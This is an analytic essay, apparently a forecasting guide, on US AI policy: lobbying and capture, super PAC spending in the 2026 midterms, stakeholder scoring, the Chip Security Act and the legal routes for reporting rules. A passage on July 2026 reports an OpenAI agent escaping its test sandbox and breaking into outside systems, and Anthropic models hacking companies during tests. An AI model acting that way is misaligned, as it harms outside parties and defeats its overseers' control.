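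*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns about regulatory capture but argues that technology companies may not be the only danger. It argues that in recent decades they have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. Lawyers, health-care companies, schools and media companies could also try to influence a central AI regulator if AI threatened their income.

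Wei and colleagues count a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. A good law that industry supported would not count. Most of the people they interviewed did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. The majority worried that industry influence would weaken regulation or prevent it. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition.

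A large developer may support mandatory audits for either or both of two reasons. It may be seeking regulatory capture, through a law that matches its existing practice, burdens competitors and satisfies voters before they ask for something stricter. It may also want to avoid a serious accident, which would benefit both the company and the public, and a law lets it spend money on safety without losing ground to a competitor that doesn't. Anthropic's support for stronger safeguards is consistent with either motive.

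The bill's text and the company's lobbying are better evidence of why the company supports the bill than its stated motives. Capture is more likely if the company would choose and pay its own auditor, if the standard requires nothing new of it, or if it asks privately for weaker terms than it supports in public. Wei and colleagues write that many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private than in public. A real shared interest is more likely if the company accepts new costs, surprise checks and an auditor it can't dismiss. Sponsors can accept a company's support without accepting all the changes it wants.

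### How companies try to influence policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people at US government offices, research organisations and civil society groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Experts in 15 interviews identified agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider, as an important way for companies to influence policy. Thirteen identified direct advocacy, ten influence through academia, and nine the selective release of information. Only four thought donations and gifts were important at the time.

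These counts show which channels were noticed by informed outsiders, not how much those channels changed policy. The sample is small. The interviews also took place before the large AI campaign committees existed, so the low count for donations is out of date.

Lobbying records are more objective but incomplete. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them. In 2023, industry also accounted for 77 per cent of the registered AI meetings held by senior members of the European Commission. These figures are too old to use for 2025 or 2026, but companies file US federal lobbying reports every quarter, so a forecaster can look up recent ones. Each report gives a single total for all the issues it lists, so a chipmaker's total may cover taxes and tariffs as well as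 chip tracking. Companies also do not have to disclose which side they took.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 written comments on 40 US federal rule proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed short comments and duplicates, which left 2,664, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence, their comments should contain more of it than other commenters' do.

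Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations had between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Thirty-eight organisations, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, produced 55 per cent of all self-citations. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual companies did, so companies may leave some of the detailed argument to their associations.

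A citation count doesn't measure persuasion, because a company's engineers can influence an agency without citing anything, for example by saying that a requirement is impossible. Tran and colleagues could not test whether comments changed the rules, partly because many of the proposals had not led to rules. Earlier research they review found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final US rules in general. But a study of 854 rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, so an agency's reply is not evidence that the comment succeeded.

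Companies can also affect the research that officials rely on. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that a large majority of academic computer scientists have received money from large technology companies or worked for them. These ties do not show that the researchers' findings are wrong. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for attempts at influence in news articles published around large AI events. It found 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports can show that companies tried to influence a policy, but they rarely show what the policy would have been without them.

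### Money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on elections independently of candidates, fought over AI regulation in the 2026 US midterms. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws. Its donors included Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stronger safeguards, and its donors included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic did not allow its own donation to be spent on elections.

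Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, with two races still uncalled, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher success rate (85 per cent against 59 per cent) doesn't show that it used its money better. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning and eight who each have a 40 per cent chance should expect 38 + 3.2 = 41.2 wins even if its money has no effect.

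Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker that counted $79 million in spending across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' own totals are higher, probably in part because they include spending on state races and other costs. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that groups favouring industry had already spent $22 million and groups favouring safety rules nearly $28 million.

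The networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, more than two-fifths of it for or against Alex Bores, who ran for a House seat in New York City. Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the defeat removed a prominent sponsor without electing an opponent of regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes a safety advocate who doubted that Leading the Future caused the loss.

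The networks mostly stayed out of close races in the general election. A week before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. One late exception was South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, who lost.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts the AI and cryptocurrency committees together. The side they backed lost nine of the first 12 competitive races with a result, and they spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. The crypto industry's main committee alone spent $166 million in the midterms, so these figures are better evidence about crypto than about AI.

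California's legislative races went better for technology companies. A committee funded mostly by Meta and Google spent $17 million, and another funded mainly by two technology investors spent $24 million, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026). Almost all the candidates favoured by the new technology-backed committees won, often against Democrats with union support, although several Republicans backed by the Meta and Google committee lost. In one Assembly district, interest groups spent $9.2 million opposing the labour leader Ada Briceño and supporting her rival. Her campaign's internal polls had put her ahead in April, but she was eliminated in the June primary. Her defeat is better evidence that money mattered than a win in a safe seat, but that evidence depends on those polls, and there is no comparison race.

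Election spending doesn't prove influence over policy, because donors often choose candidates who would have won anyway. National conditions can also outweigh donors' spending. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes an election in which Democrats won control of Congress amid anger over data centres. Winners may also take positions their donors oppose. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he later supported state AI regulations that its donors opposed.

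Campaign money may influence legislation even when the spenders lose an election. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores may decide not to introduce an audit bill, and that decision would not appear in any count of wins and losses. Donors may also gain access to the people they helped elect, which is especially useful for blocking bills. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the network can succeed with fewer allies than its opponents need.

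### Scoring the balance of support

A forecaster can combine these judgements by giving each stakeholder three scores. Position runs from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly for). Salience, from 1 to 5, is how much the stakeholder cares about this proposal compared with other matters. Power, also from 1 to 5, is how much it can affect the decision. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita used similar inputs in his forecasting models. The weighted balance B is

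B = Σ(position × salience × power) / Σ(salience × power)

The table scores a hypothetical US requirement for yearly outside audits of frontier developers. The scores are illustrative and don't describe real companies or officials.

| Stakeholder | Position | Salience | Power | Weight (salience × power) | Position × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that favours audits | +1 | 4 | 3 | 12 | +12 |
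| Developer that prefers light rules | −1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | −16 |
| Venture investors | −2 | 4 | 3 | 12 | −24 |
| Open-weight developers | −1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | −6 |
| Safety groups | +2 | 5 | 2 | 10 | +20 |
| Unions | +1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | +4 |
| Agency that would enforce the rule | +1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | +6 |
| Chair of the responsible committee | 0 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **81** | **−4** |

The balance is −4 / 81, or about −0.05, which is slightly unfavourable. If the sponsor exempts companies below a high revenue threshold and the investors' position softens from −2 to −1, their contribution changes from −24 to −12. The total becomes +8, and the balance rises to 8 / 81, or about +0.10.

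Changing one score by a single point changed the sign of the balance, so neither result supports a confident forecast. The exercise is more useful for finding which judgements affect the balance most. A one-point change in the chair's position would move it by 15 / 81, or 0.19, while the same change for the unions would move it by 0.05. The sponsor should therefore find out what the chair thinks before spending more time on the unions, unless the unions can influence the chair.

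The average also doesn't show whether an opponent holds a veto. If the chair were strongly opposed, at −2, the balance would fall to −34 / 81, or about −0.42. That score would indicate moderate opposition, even though the chair could stop the bill completely by refusing to schedule it, unless the sponsor found another route. A forecaster should therefore list everyone who holds a veto and check their positions separately before relying on the balance.

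## Judging whether political conditions favour the proposal

People who hold vetoes can change their positions within weeks. In late September 2026, Nvidia was pressing the Trump administration to have chip export limits dropped from the annual defence bill. By 3 December, the last committee chairman who could have kept the limits out had approved them. A forecaster therefore needs to consider the conditions around a proposal as well as its supporters and opponents, and to reassess them after an election or a scandal.

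### Five conditions to check

A forecaster can start with how much attention voters and legislators pay to the problem. Hearings and news coverage about the specific failure a proposal would reveal are better signs than attention to AI in general, because someone who is angry about electricity bills near a data centre may have no view on whether developers should report accidents.

Party control determines who schedules hearings and votes, but a majority often can't pass a law alone. After the November 2026 midterms, Democrats held at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Congress that starts in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in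 the Senate if everyone voted. Members of a majority may also compete with each other, and some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

The president's position matters because a president can veto a bill, lobby while negotiators settle its text, and later decide how strictly an agency enforces it. Committee votes are a poor guide to what a president will do. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip exports to China, even though Roll Call (2026) described the White House as a prominent opponent of the policy.

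Rival priorities can stop a bill for reasons unrelated to its content. Sponsors often attach measures to the defence authorisation act because Congress passes it every year. But in July 2026 Senate Democrats blocked debate on it over the war with Iran, as CBS News reported in *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. The motion got 50 votes to 46, ten short of the number needed. The House passed its own version by only 216–212 and added an unrelated bill on voter eligibility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The fate of any monitoring measure in the defence bill therefore depended on disputes over a war and voting rules. In mid-November the law firm Holland & Knight still described the bill's future as uncertain in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

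The last condition is that a drafted bill is ready when the issue gets attention. A sponsor's announcement is weak evidence of this. Stronger evidence includes a published text, cosponsors from both parties, a committee vote and signs that the agency that would enforce the bill has commented.

### How the Chip Security Act reached the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced a similar bill the following week. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the House bill would have required makers of AI chips to include technology that verifies a chip's location before exporting it. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, was the lead sponsor, and the cosponsors included the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee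 on competition with China.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, ten months after it was introduced and a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro smuggling indictment. *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Bill Huizenga, reported a 42–0 vote. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) instead reported a voice vote, which would leave no record of who supported the bill. The Bloomberg article also described the indictment as giving the bill new urgency.

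By then the sponsors had made the bill easier to accept. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credited technical assistance from the administration and feedback from industry, and presented the bill as carrying out part of Trump's AI Action Plan. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the committee's text with the original. Rehman is not a lawyer but quotes the main clauses:

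- The Commerce Department would have one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The original bill allowed 180 days.
- Periodic on-site audits or inventories would count as a mechanism, so a company might not have to track chips electronically at all.
- The mechanism would have to detect diversion only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.
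- Commerce would have two years to assess more advanced mechanisms, where the original gave it one. It "may" then require them within another two years, where the original said "shall".

According to *Tech* (2026), a news item reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, the Senate's defence bill was set in July to include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The three acts would be added through a "manager's amendment", which the senators in charge of a large bill often use to combine agreed changes. *Tech* (2026) interprets this as a sign of broad support among senior senators, but also reports significant opposition from the technology industry and no public position from the administration.

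In late September, Nvidia and its competitor AMD tried to weaken the package by urging the administration to get the export restrictions removed and by seeking changes to the Chip Security Act, according to a Politico report cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. A month later, a scandal damaged Nvidia's position.

On 29 October, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. Huang later said he did not believe she was an intelligence asset, according to IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling': Tim Scott Threatens to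 Subpoena Lutnick*. For the bill, the important point was that its most powerful opponent now had a public connection to the kind of smuggling it was meant to detect. The main events, mostly as Lau and colleagues date them, came close together:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October | The New York Times publishes the Megaspeed story |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |
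| 8 November | Huang acknowledges the relationship |
| 12 November | Huang resigns |
| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates Huang after Trump lobbies its board; the Commerce Department restricts exports to Megaspeed |
| 30 November | Nvidia announces that some overseas customers must use its tracking tool |
| 3 December | Senator Tim Scott approves the three chip bills for the defence package |

Sponsors from both parties cited the affair in calling for the bills to stay in the package, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work for them, and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, also supported adding chip restrictions. The White House added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act and gave technical feedback on the Match Act but did not endorse them.

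Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the measures on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Bloomberg reporter Eastland wrote that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. Scott gave it shortly before opening a televised hearing with Huang.

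The Chip Security Act was still not law when Eastland reported Scott's decision on 4 December. Negotiators had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. People familiar with the talks described the changes to the three bills as minimal. Eastland summarised the tracking requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", so the inventory option had apparently survived. If Congress enacted the March deadlines in December 2026, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027, and the more advanced one could come as late as December 2030 or not at all.

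In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted its military funding. That is a strong reason to sign, but not a guarantee. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence authorisation acts for six fiscal years, most recently 2021, became law after a presidential veto. In the same Marketplace article, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group, put the chance that "at least a couple" of the chip measures would pass as high as 65 per cent. His figure is an upper estimate for a group of bills, so it doesn't give the odds for chip tracking alone.

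### The GAIN AI Act a year earlier

The closest comparison is the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks championed and supporters tried to pass through the previous year's defence bill. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to US customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. It concerned sales rather than monitoring, but it had the same main opponent as the Chip Security Act, whose supporters also used a defence bill.

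GAIN had made more formal progress. The Senate included it in the defence bill it first passed, according to a news report reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2025), and LegiScan's *US SB2296* records that vote as 77–20. Negotiators removed it when they reconciled the House and Senate versions. Eastland attributes the removal to lobbying led by Nvidia and backed by the White House. At the December 2026 hearing, Banks, a sponsor of GAIN, claimed to Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it.

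The 2026 measures were in a weaker formal position. In July, the full Senate had voted against starting debate. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's version. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) reports that on 23 November the export ban was only in a proposed Senate amendment, and the House-passed bill had nothing comparable. A forecaster who looked only at recorded votes would have given GAIN the better chance.

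In both years, the decisive stage was a private negotiation. GAIN failed at that stage because a determined company had the president's support. Nvidia wanted similar support in 2026, but by then the White House was adding its own text to one of the bills.

### Did politics or technology make the difference?

The comparison with GAIN can't show that politics, rather than technology, determined the outcome, because the two bills required different things. The three bills that Scott approved together are better evidence. The AI Overwatch Act limits sales and the Match Act limits exports of equipment, and neither depends on verifying a chip's location. An improvement in tracking could explain the progress of the Chip Security Act, but not that of the other two.

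The tools had also changed very little that autumn. On 30 November Nvidia said that some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI would have to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they had and where. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The software dated from 2025 and already covered more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, but now some customers had to use it. Nvidia announced this three days before Huang's hearing, when both parties' House leaders already supported chip restrictions.

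Existing software may still have helped. If no company had a working product, Scott would have found it harder to dismiss the industry's objection that tracking was untested. Nvidia's decision further weakened that objection but left the question of cheating open.

The bill's flexible wording is a stronger rival explanation. If a company can comply through periodic inventories, legislators don't have to settle whether location signals are reliable. The looser terms were in place by March, so they could help explain the unanimous committee vote and the bill's inclusion in July, both of which preceded the Megaspeed story. They explain Scott's December approval less well, because the chipmakers were still seeking changes in September and the text changed little after that. The Match Act did get softer terms during the negotiations. An earlier version would have banned equipment makers such as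 ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the softened version would let them do so with US permission.

The effect of the midterms is hard to separate from that of the scandal because the election came five days after the first Megaspeed report. Democrats gained influence even before the new Congress met. Their negotiating position on a separate bill about building permits grew stronger after the election, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026). Republicans who wanted their own version of the defence bill had to finish it before January. But the chip measures already had support from both parties in July, and Scott, a Republican, would have been chairman in December whichever party won.

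Nvidia may also have had less to lose. It told investors not to expect any revenue from China and said it had stopped selling its H200 chips there, so a ban on advanced sales would have cost it little in the short term. But it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, and it may have hoped to sell better ones later. Lost Chinese sales also do little to explain Nvidia's position on the tracking bill, whose costs fall on exports to every foreign country. A data centre in Singapore or the Gulf would have to comply whether or not Nvidia sold chips to China.

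The evidence partly supports the political explanation. The technology had barely changed since September, when Nvidia was still trying to remove or rewrite the measures, so political events probably determined whether they survived the final negotiation. The scandal is the most likely single cause, since it damaged the bills' main opponent and put the administration's licensing decisions under scrutiny. But nobody can know what Scott would have done without it, and the election may have had the same effect. More than a year of drafting also helped the bill by reducing its technical requirements.

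### What the AI incidents of July 2026 changed

Four months earlier, a more direct failure of AI safety had quickly produced bills but much less progress. During a test, an OpenAI agent escaped its isolated environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, an AI software platform. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests mistakenly connected to the internet.

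Legislators responded within days. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on 21 July that would create a framework for testing frontier models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. Warner's bill came out the day OpenAI accepted responsibility, so his staff had probably drafted much of it earlier.

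*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a 269-page draft, published on 4 June by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, that would put binding duties on large frontier developers. Even before the July incidents, the draft faced opposition over preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal law on the same matter. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Lieu, said the draft could not be the basis for productive talks. The incidents didn't settle that dispute. The FRONTIER Act, a related bill by the same two sponsors, had not reached the House floor by mid-September, and Trahan was still rewriting it in November.

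Timing was one disadvantage for the new AI bills. On 21 July the House settled which amendments to the defence bill it would consider, and it passed the bill the next day, so the Kill Switch Act arrived one day too late for that version. The Chip Security Act had cleared committee and had a place in the Senate's package more than three months before its scandal. Its supporters only had to keep it there, while the new bills' sponsors still needed hearings, allies and an agreed text.

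The chip bills were also easier to agree on, because they were aimed at China and didn't override state laws. Rules for frontier developers divided legislators who all wanted more safety, because some feared that a weak federal law would replace stronger state ones. The White House had also announced Gold Eagle, a centre for sharing information about software flaws found by AI, two days before Hugging Face's disclosure, and was negotiating voluntary standards with developers. These efforts let officials show they were acting without a new law.

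The incidents may still affect later decisions. On 29 September, Senators Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a narrower bill that would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report acute national security risks within 72 hours. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* relays a report that the notification system came from a bill Gillibrand had introduced in June, before the incidents. In November, more than two dozen House members formed a caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on how to respond. Democrats and outside groups also said they would examine how companies disclose safety incidents.

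An incident can make legislators more willing to introduce a bill or hold a hearing, but it doesn't give the sponsor a committee majority or settle what the bill should contain. When a bill is introduced a week after an accident, it is reasonable to raise the estimated chance of enactment only slightly, and to raise it more if there is an agreed text or a scheduled committee vote. The comparison between the chip scandal and the July incidents rests on one case of each, so it can't show which differences mattered most.

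### Whether public concern is support for monitoring

Polls in 2026 found wide support for more regulation. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported by Hendrix, 65 per cent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The figure was 77 per cent among Democrats and 53 per cent among Republicans, so a sponsor from either party could claim majority support among their own party's voters.

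The survey result is about regulation in general. A respondent who wants a ban on deepfakes can give the same answer as one who wants audits of frontier developers, and neither has had to consider what a rule would cost. The survey therefore gives legislators some political protection if they support a monitoring bill, but it doesn't show that voters want one.

An NBC exit poll of midterm voters is even harder to interpret. Lau and colleagues report that more than half said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. They describe this as an apparent mandate to address AI policy but don't quote the question. Because the result combines two subjects, it doesn't show how many voters cared about AI itself. If, hypothetically, 40 per cent cared about data centres and another 15 per cent cared only about AI systems, the combined figure would be 55 per cent, although most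 of those voters would be thinking about land, water or electricity. The figure also doesn't show which policies voters wanted, since a voter who hopes for data-centre jobs may care as much as one who opposes construction.

Congress soon showed that it could respond to concern about data centres without monitoring AI. On 3 December, the day Scott approved the chip measures, Trump signed a law to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. It requires new data centres to have plans to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or to build their own power supply, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. That could satisfy a voter worried about electricity bills, even though the law gives the government no information about the models running in the data centres.

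Concern about data centres can still help a monitoring proposal if the sponsor connects the two. For example, a requirement to report a site's computing power alongside its electricity use would interest both local residents and AI regulators. Without such a connection, the two causes compete for the same hearings and floor time.

To measure support for monitoring, a pollster would have to describe the requirement and its drawbacks. The pollster could ask whether AI companies should have to report serious failures to a federal agency even if this delays new products, and then whether respondents would vote against a candidate who disagreed with them. If many people answered yes to the first question and few to the second, a legislator could expect approval for supporting the bill but little punishment for letting it die in committee.

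## Choosing a legal route that lasts

A sponsor whose bill is stuck in committee can ask the president or an agency to impose the requirement instead. That is usually faster, but a later administration can reverse the requirement almost as quickly. The table compares the four main federal routes in the United States.

| Route | Speed | Veto points | Who can undo it | What it needs to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
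| Executive order | Days or weeks once the president agrees | The president; courts, if someone sues | Any later president, with a signature | An existing law that gives the power to compel, and an agency to use it |
| Agency rule | Days for a finished interim rule; often a year or more with a proposal and comments | The agency's head, White House reviewers, courts | The agency, with a new rule or by not enforcing the old one; Congress | Legal authority, and staff to receive and check reports |
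| Stand-alone statute | Usually years | Each committee responsible, leaders of both chambers, 60 votes in the Senate, the president | A later Congress, normally with the president's signature; courts | Yearly funding and, in most cases, agency rules |
| Attachment to a must-pass bill | About one chance a year | The bill's managers, chairs responsible for the attached subject, final negotiators, the president | The same as for a statute | The same as for a statute |

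Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive order has an 80 per cent chance of being signed and would last 15 months, while a statute has a 15 per cent chance of enactment and would last ten years. The expected time in force is 0.8 × 15 = 12 months for the order and 0.15 × 120 = 18 months for the statute. The order may still be better if the danger is imminent. A sponsor can also pursue both, because Congress can later write an order's requirements into law.

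In the United States, a statute on AI has outlasted an executive order. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* reproduces the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of a defence authorisation act. The Act coordinates research and doesn't require monitoring, but it has survived two changes of president. A note in the same chapter records the revocation of Executive Order 14110, which lasted less than 15 months.

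### The 2023 duty to report large training runs

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The companies had to tell the government about:

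- current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities.

Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster running at that rate would reach the main training threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. At a more realistic 40 per cent of its maximum, it would take about 29 days. Commerce would therefore learn of sites that could complete a reportable training run within weeks, even if nobody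 had started one.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information to assess whether industry can support national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, criticised this use of a Cold War law, pointing out that worries about discrimination and lost jobs had also driven the order. BIS, the export-control bureau that had to carry out the duty, tied each question to defence. It argued that the military would use these models in equipment and software, so the government needed to know whether they were reliable and secure, and whether adversaries could use them to build weapons.

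BIS sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, major developers and computing providers had answered it by the time BIS proposed a permanent rule that September.

The permanent version, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have worked in four steps:

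1. Every quarter, a company would email BIS if it had carried out a training run or acquired a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months.
2. BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one.
4. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

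BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on reports. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's work. BIS promised to keep the answers confidential. The reporting burden was small and fell on rich companies, so it is a poor explanation on its own for the rule's failure.

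Comments closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the next president took office. President Trump revoked the order on his first day, 20 January 2025, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Another order that month, printed in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. In February 2026, an automated tracker showed no final rule for the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal.

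Even if BIS had finished the reporting rule in time, the new administration might have declined to enforce it. On 15 January 2025 BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended export licensing for AI chips across most of the world. The new administration announced that it would not enforce that rule, although it did not formally rescind it until November 2026. Revoking the 2023 order didn't change the Defense Production Act, however, so a president who wanted the reports again could try to require them under that act.

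### The proposed checks on cloud customers

The 2023 order also told Commerce to propose that US cloud providers report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have to check their customers' identities and report such training too. These duties rested on emergency economic powers, a different legal basis from the one for developers' reports.

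The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the proposal in January 2024 as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. Providers would have had to run "customer identification programs" similar to the checks that banks make. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, shared the aim of stopping foreign hackers from using US clouds but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed checks would be ineffective.

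The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and no final rule or formal withdrawal appears to have followed. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed, and cloud providers have no duty to follow a proposed rule. It is best treated as dormant, but anyone who needs to rely on its status should check the official docket under RIN 0694-AJ35.

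The identity checks have a better chance of revival than the reports on AI training. According to the law firm Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), the proposal also implemented an order from January 2021, at the end of Trump's first term. That order could still support identity checks, but the instruction to report training runs came from the order that Trump revoked.

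### The voluntary framework of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that asked developers to give the government voluntary early access to frontier models. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) reports that agencies had until 1 August to design the arrangements. The government would get up to 30 days with a model before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

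The 2023 duty selected models by training compute, which a company can estimate before training begins. The new framework in the June order selects them by their cybersecurity capabilities, which someone has to test. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) describes classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency runs to test these capabilities. A model with dangerous biological knowledge but ordinary hacking skills might therefore fall outside the framework.

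No agency can use the order to make participation compulsory. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the text rules out mandatory licensing or clearance before release. But the government has other ways to pressure developers. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted them around the end of June after talks with the company. A developer that remembers this dispute may be less willing to refuse a voluntary request.

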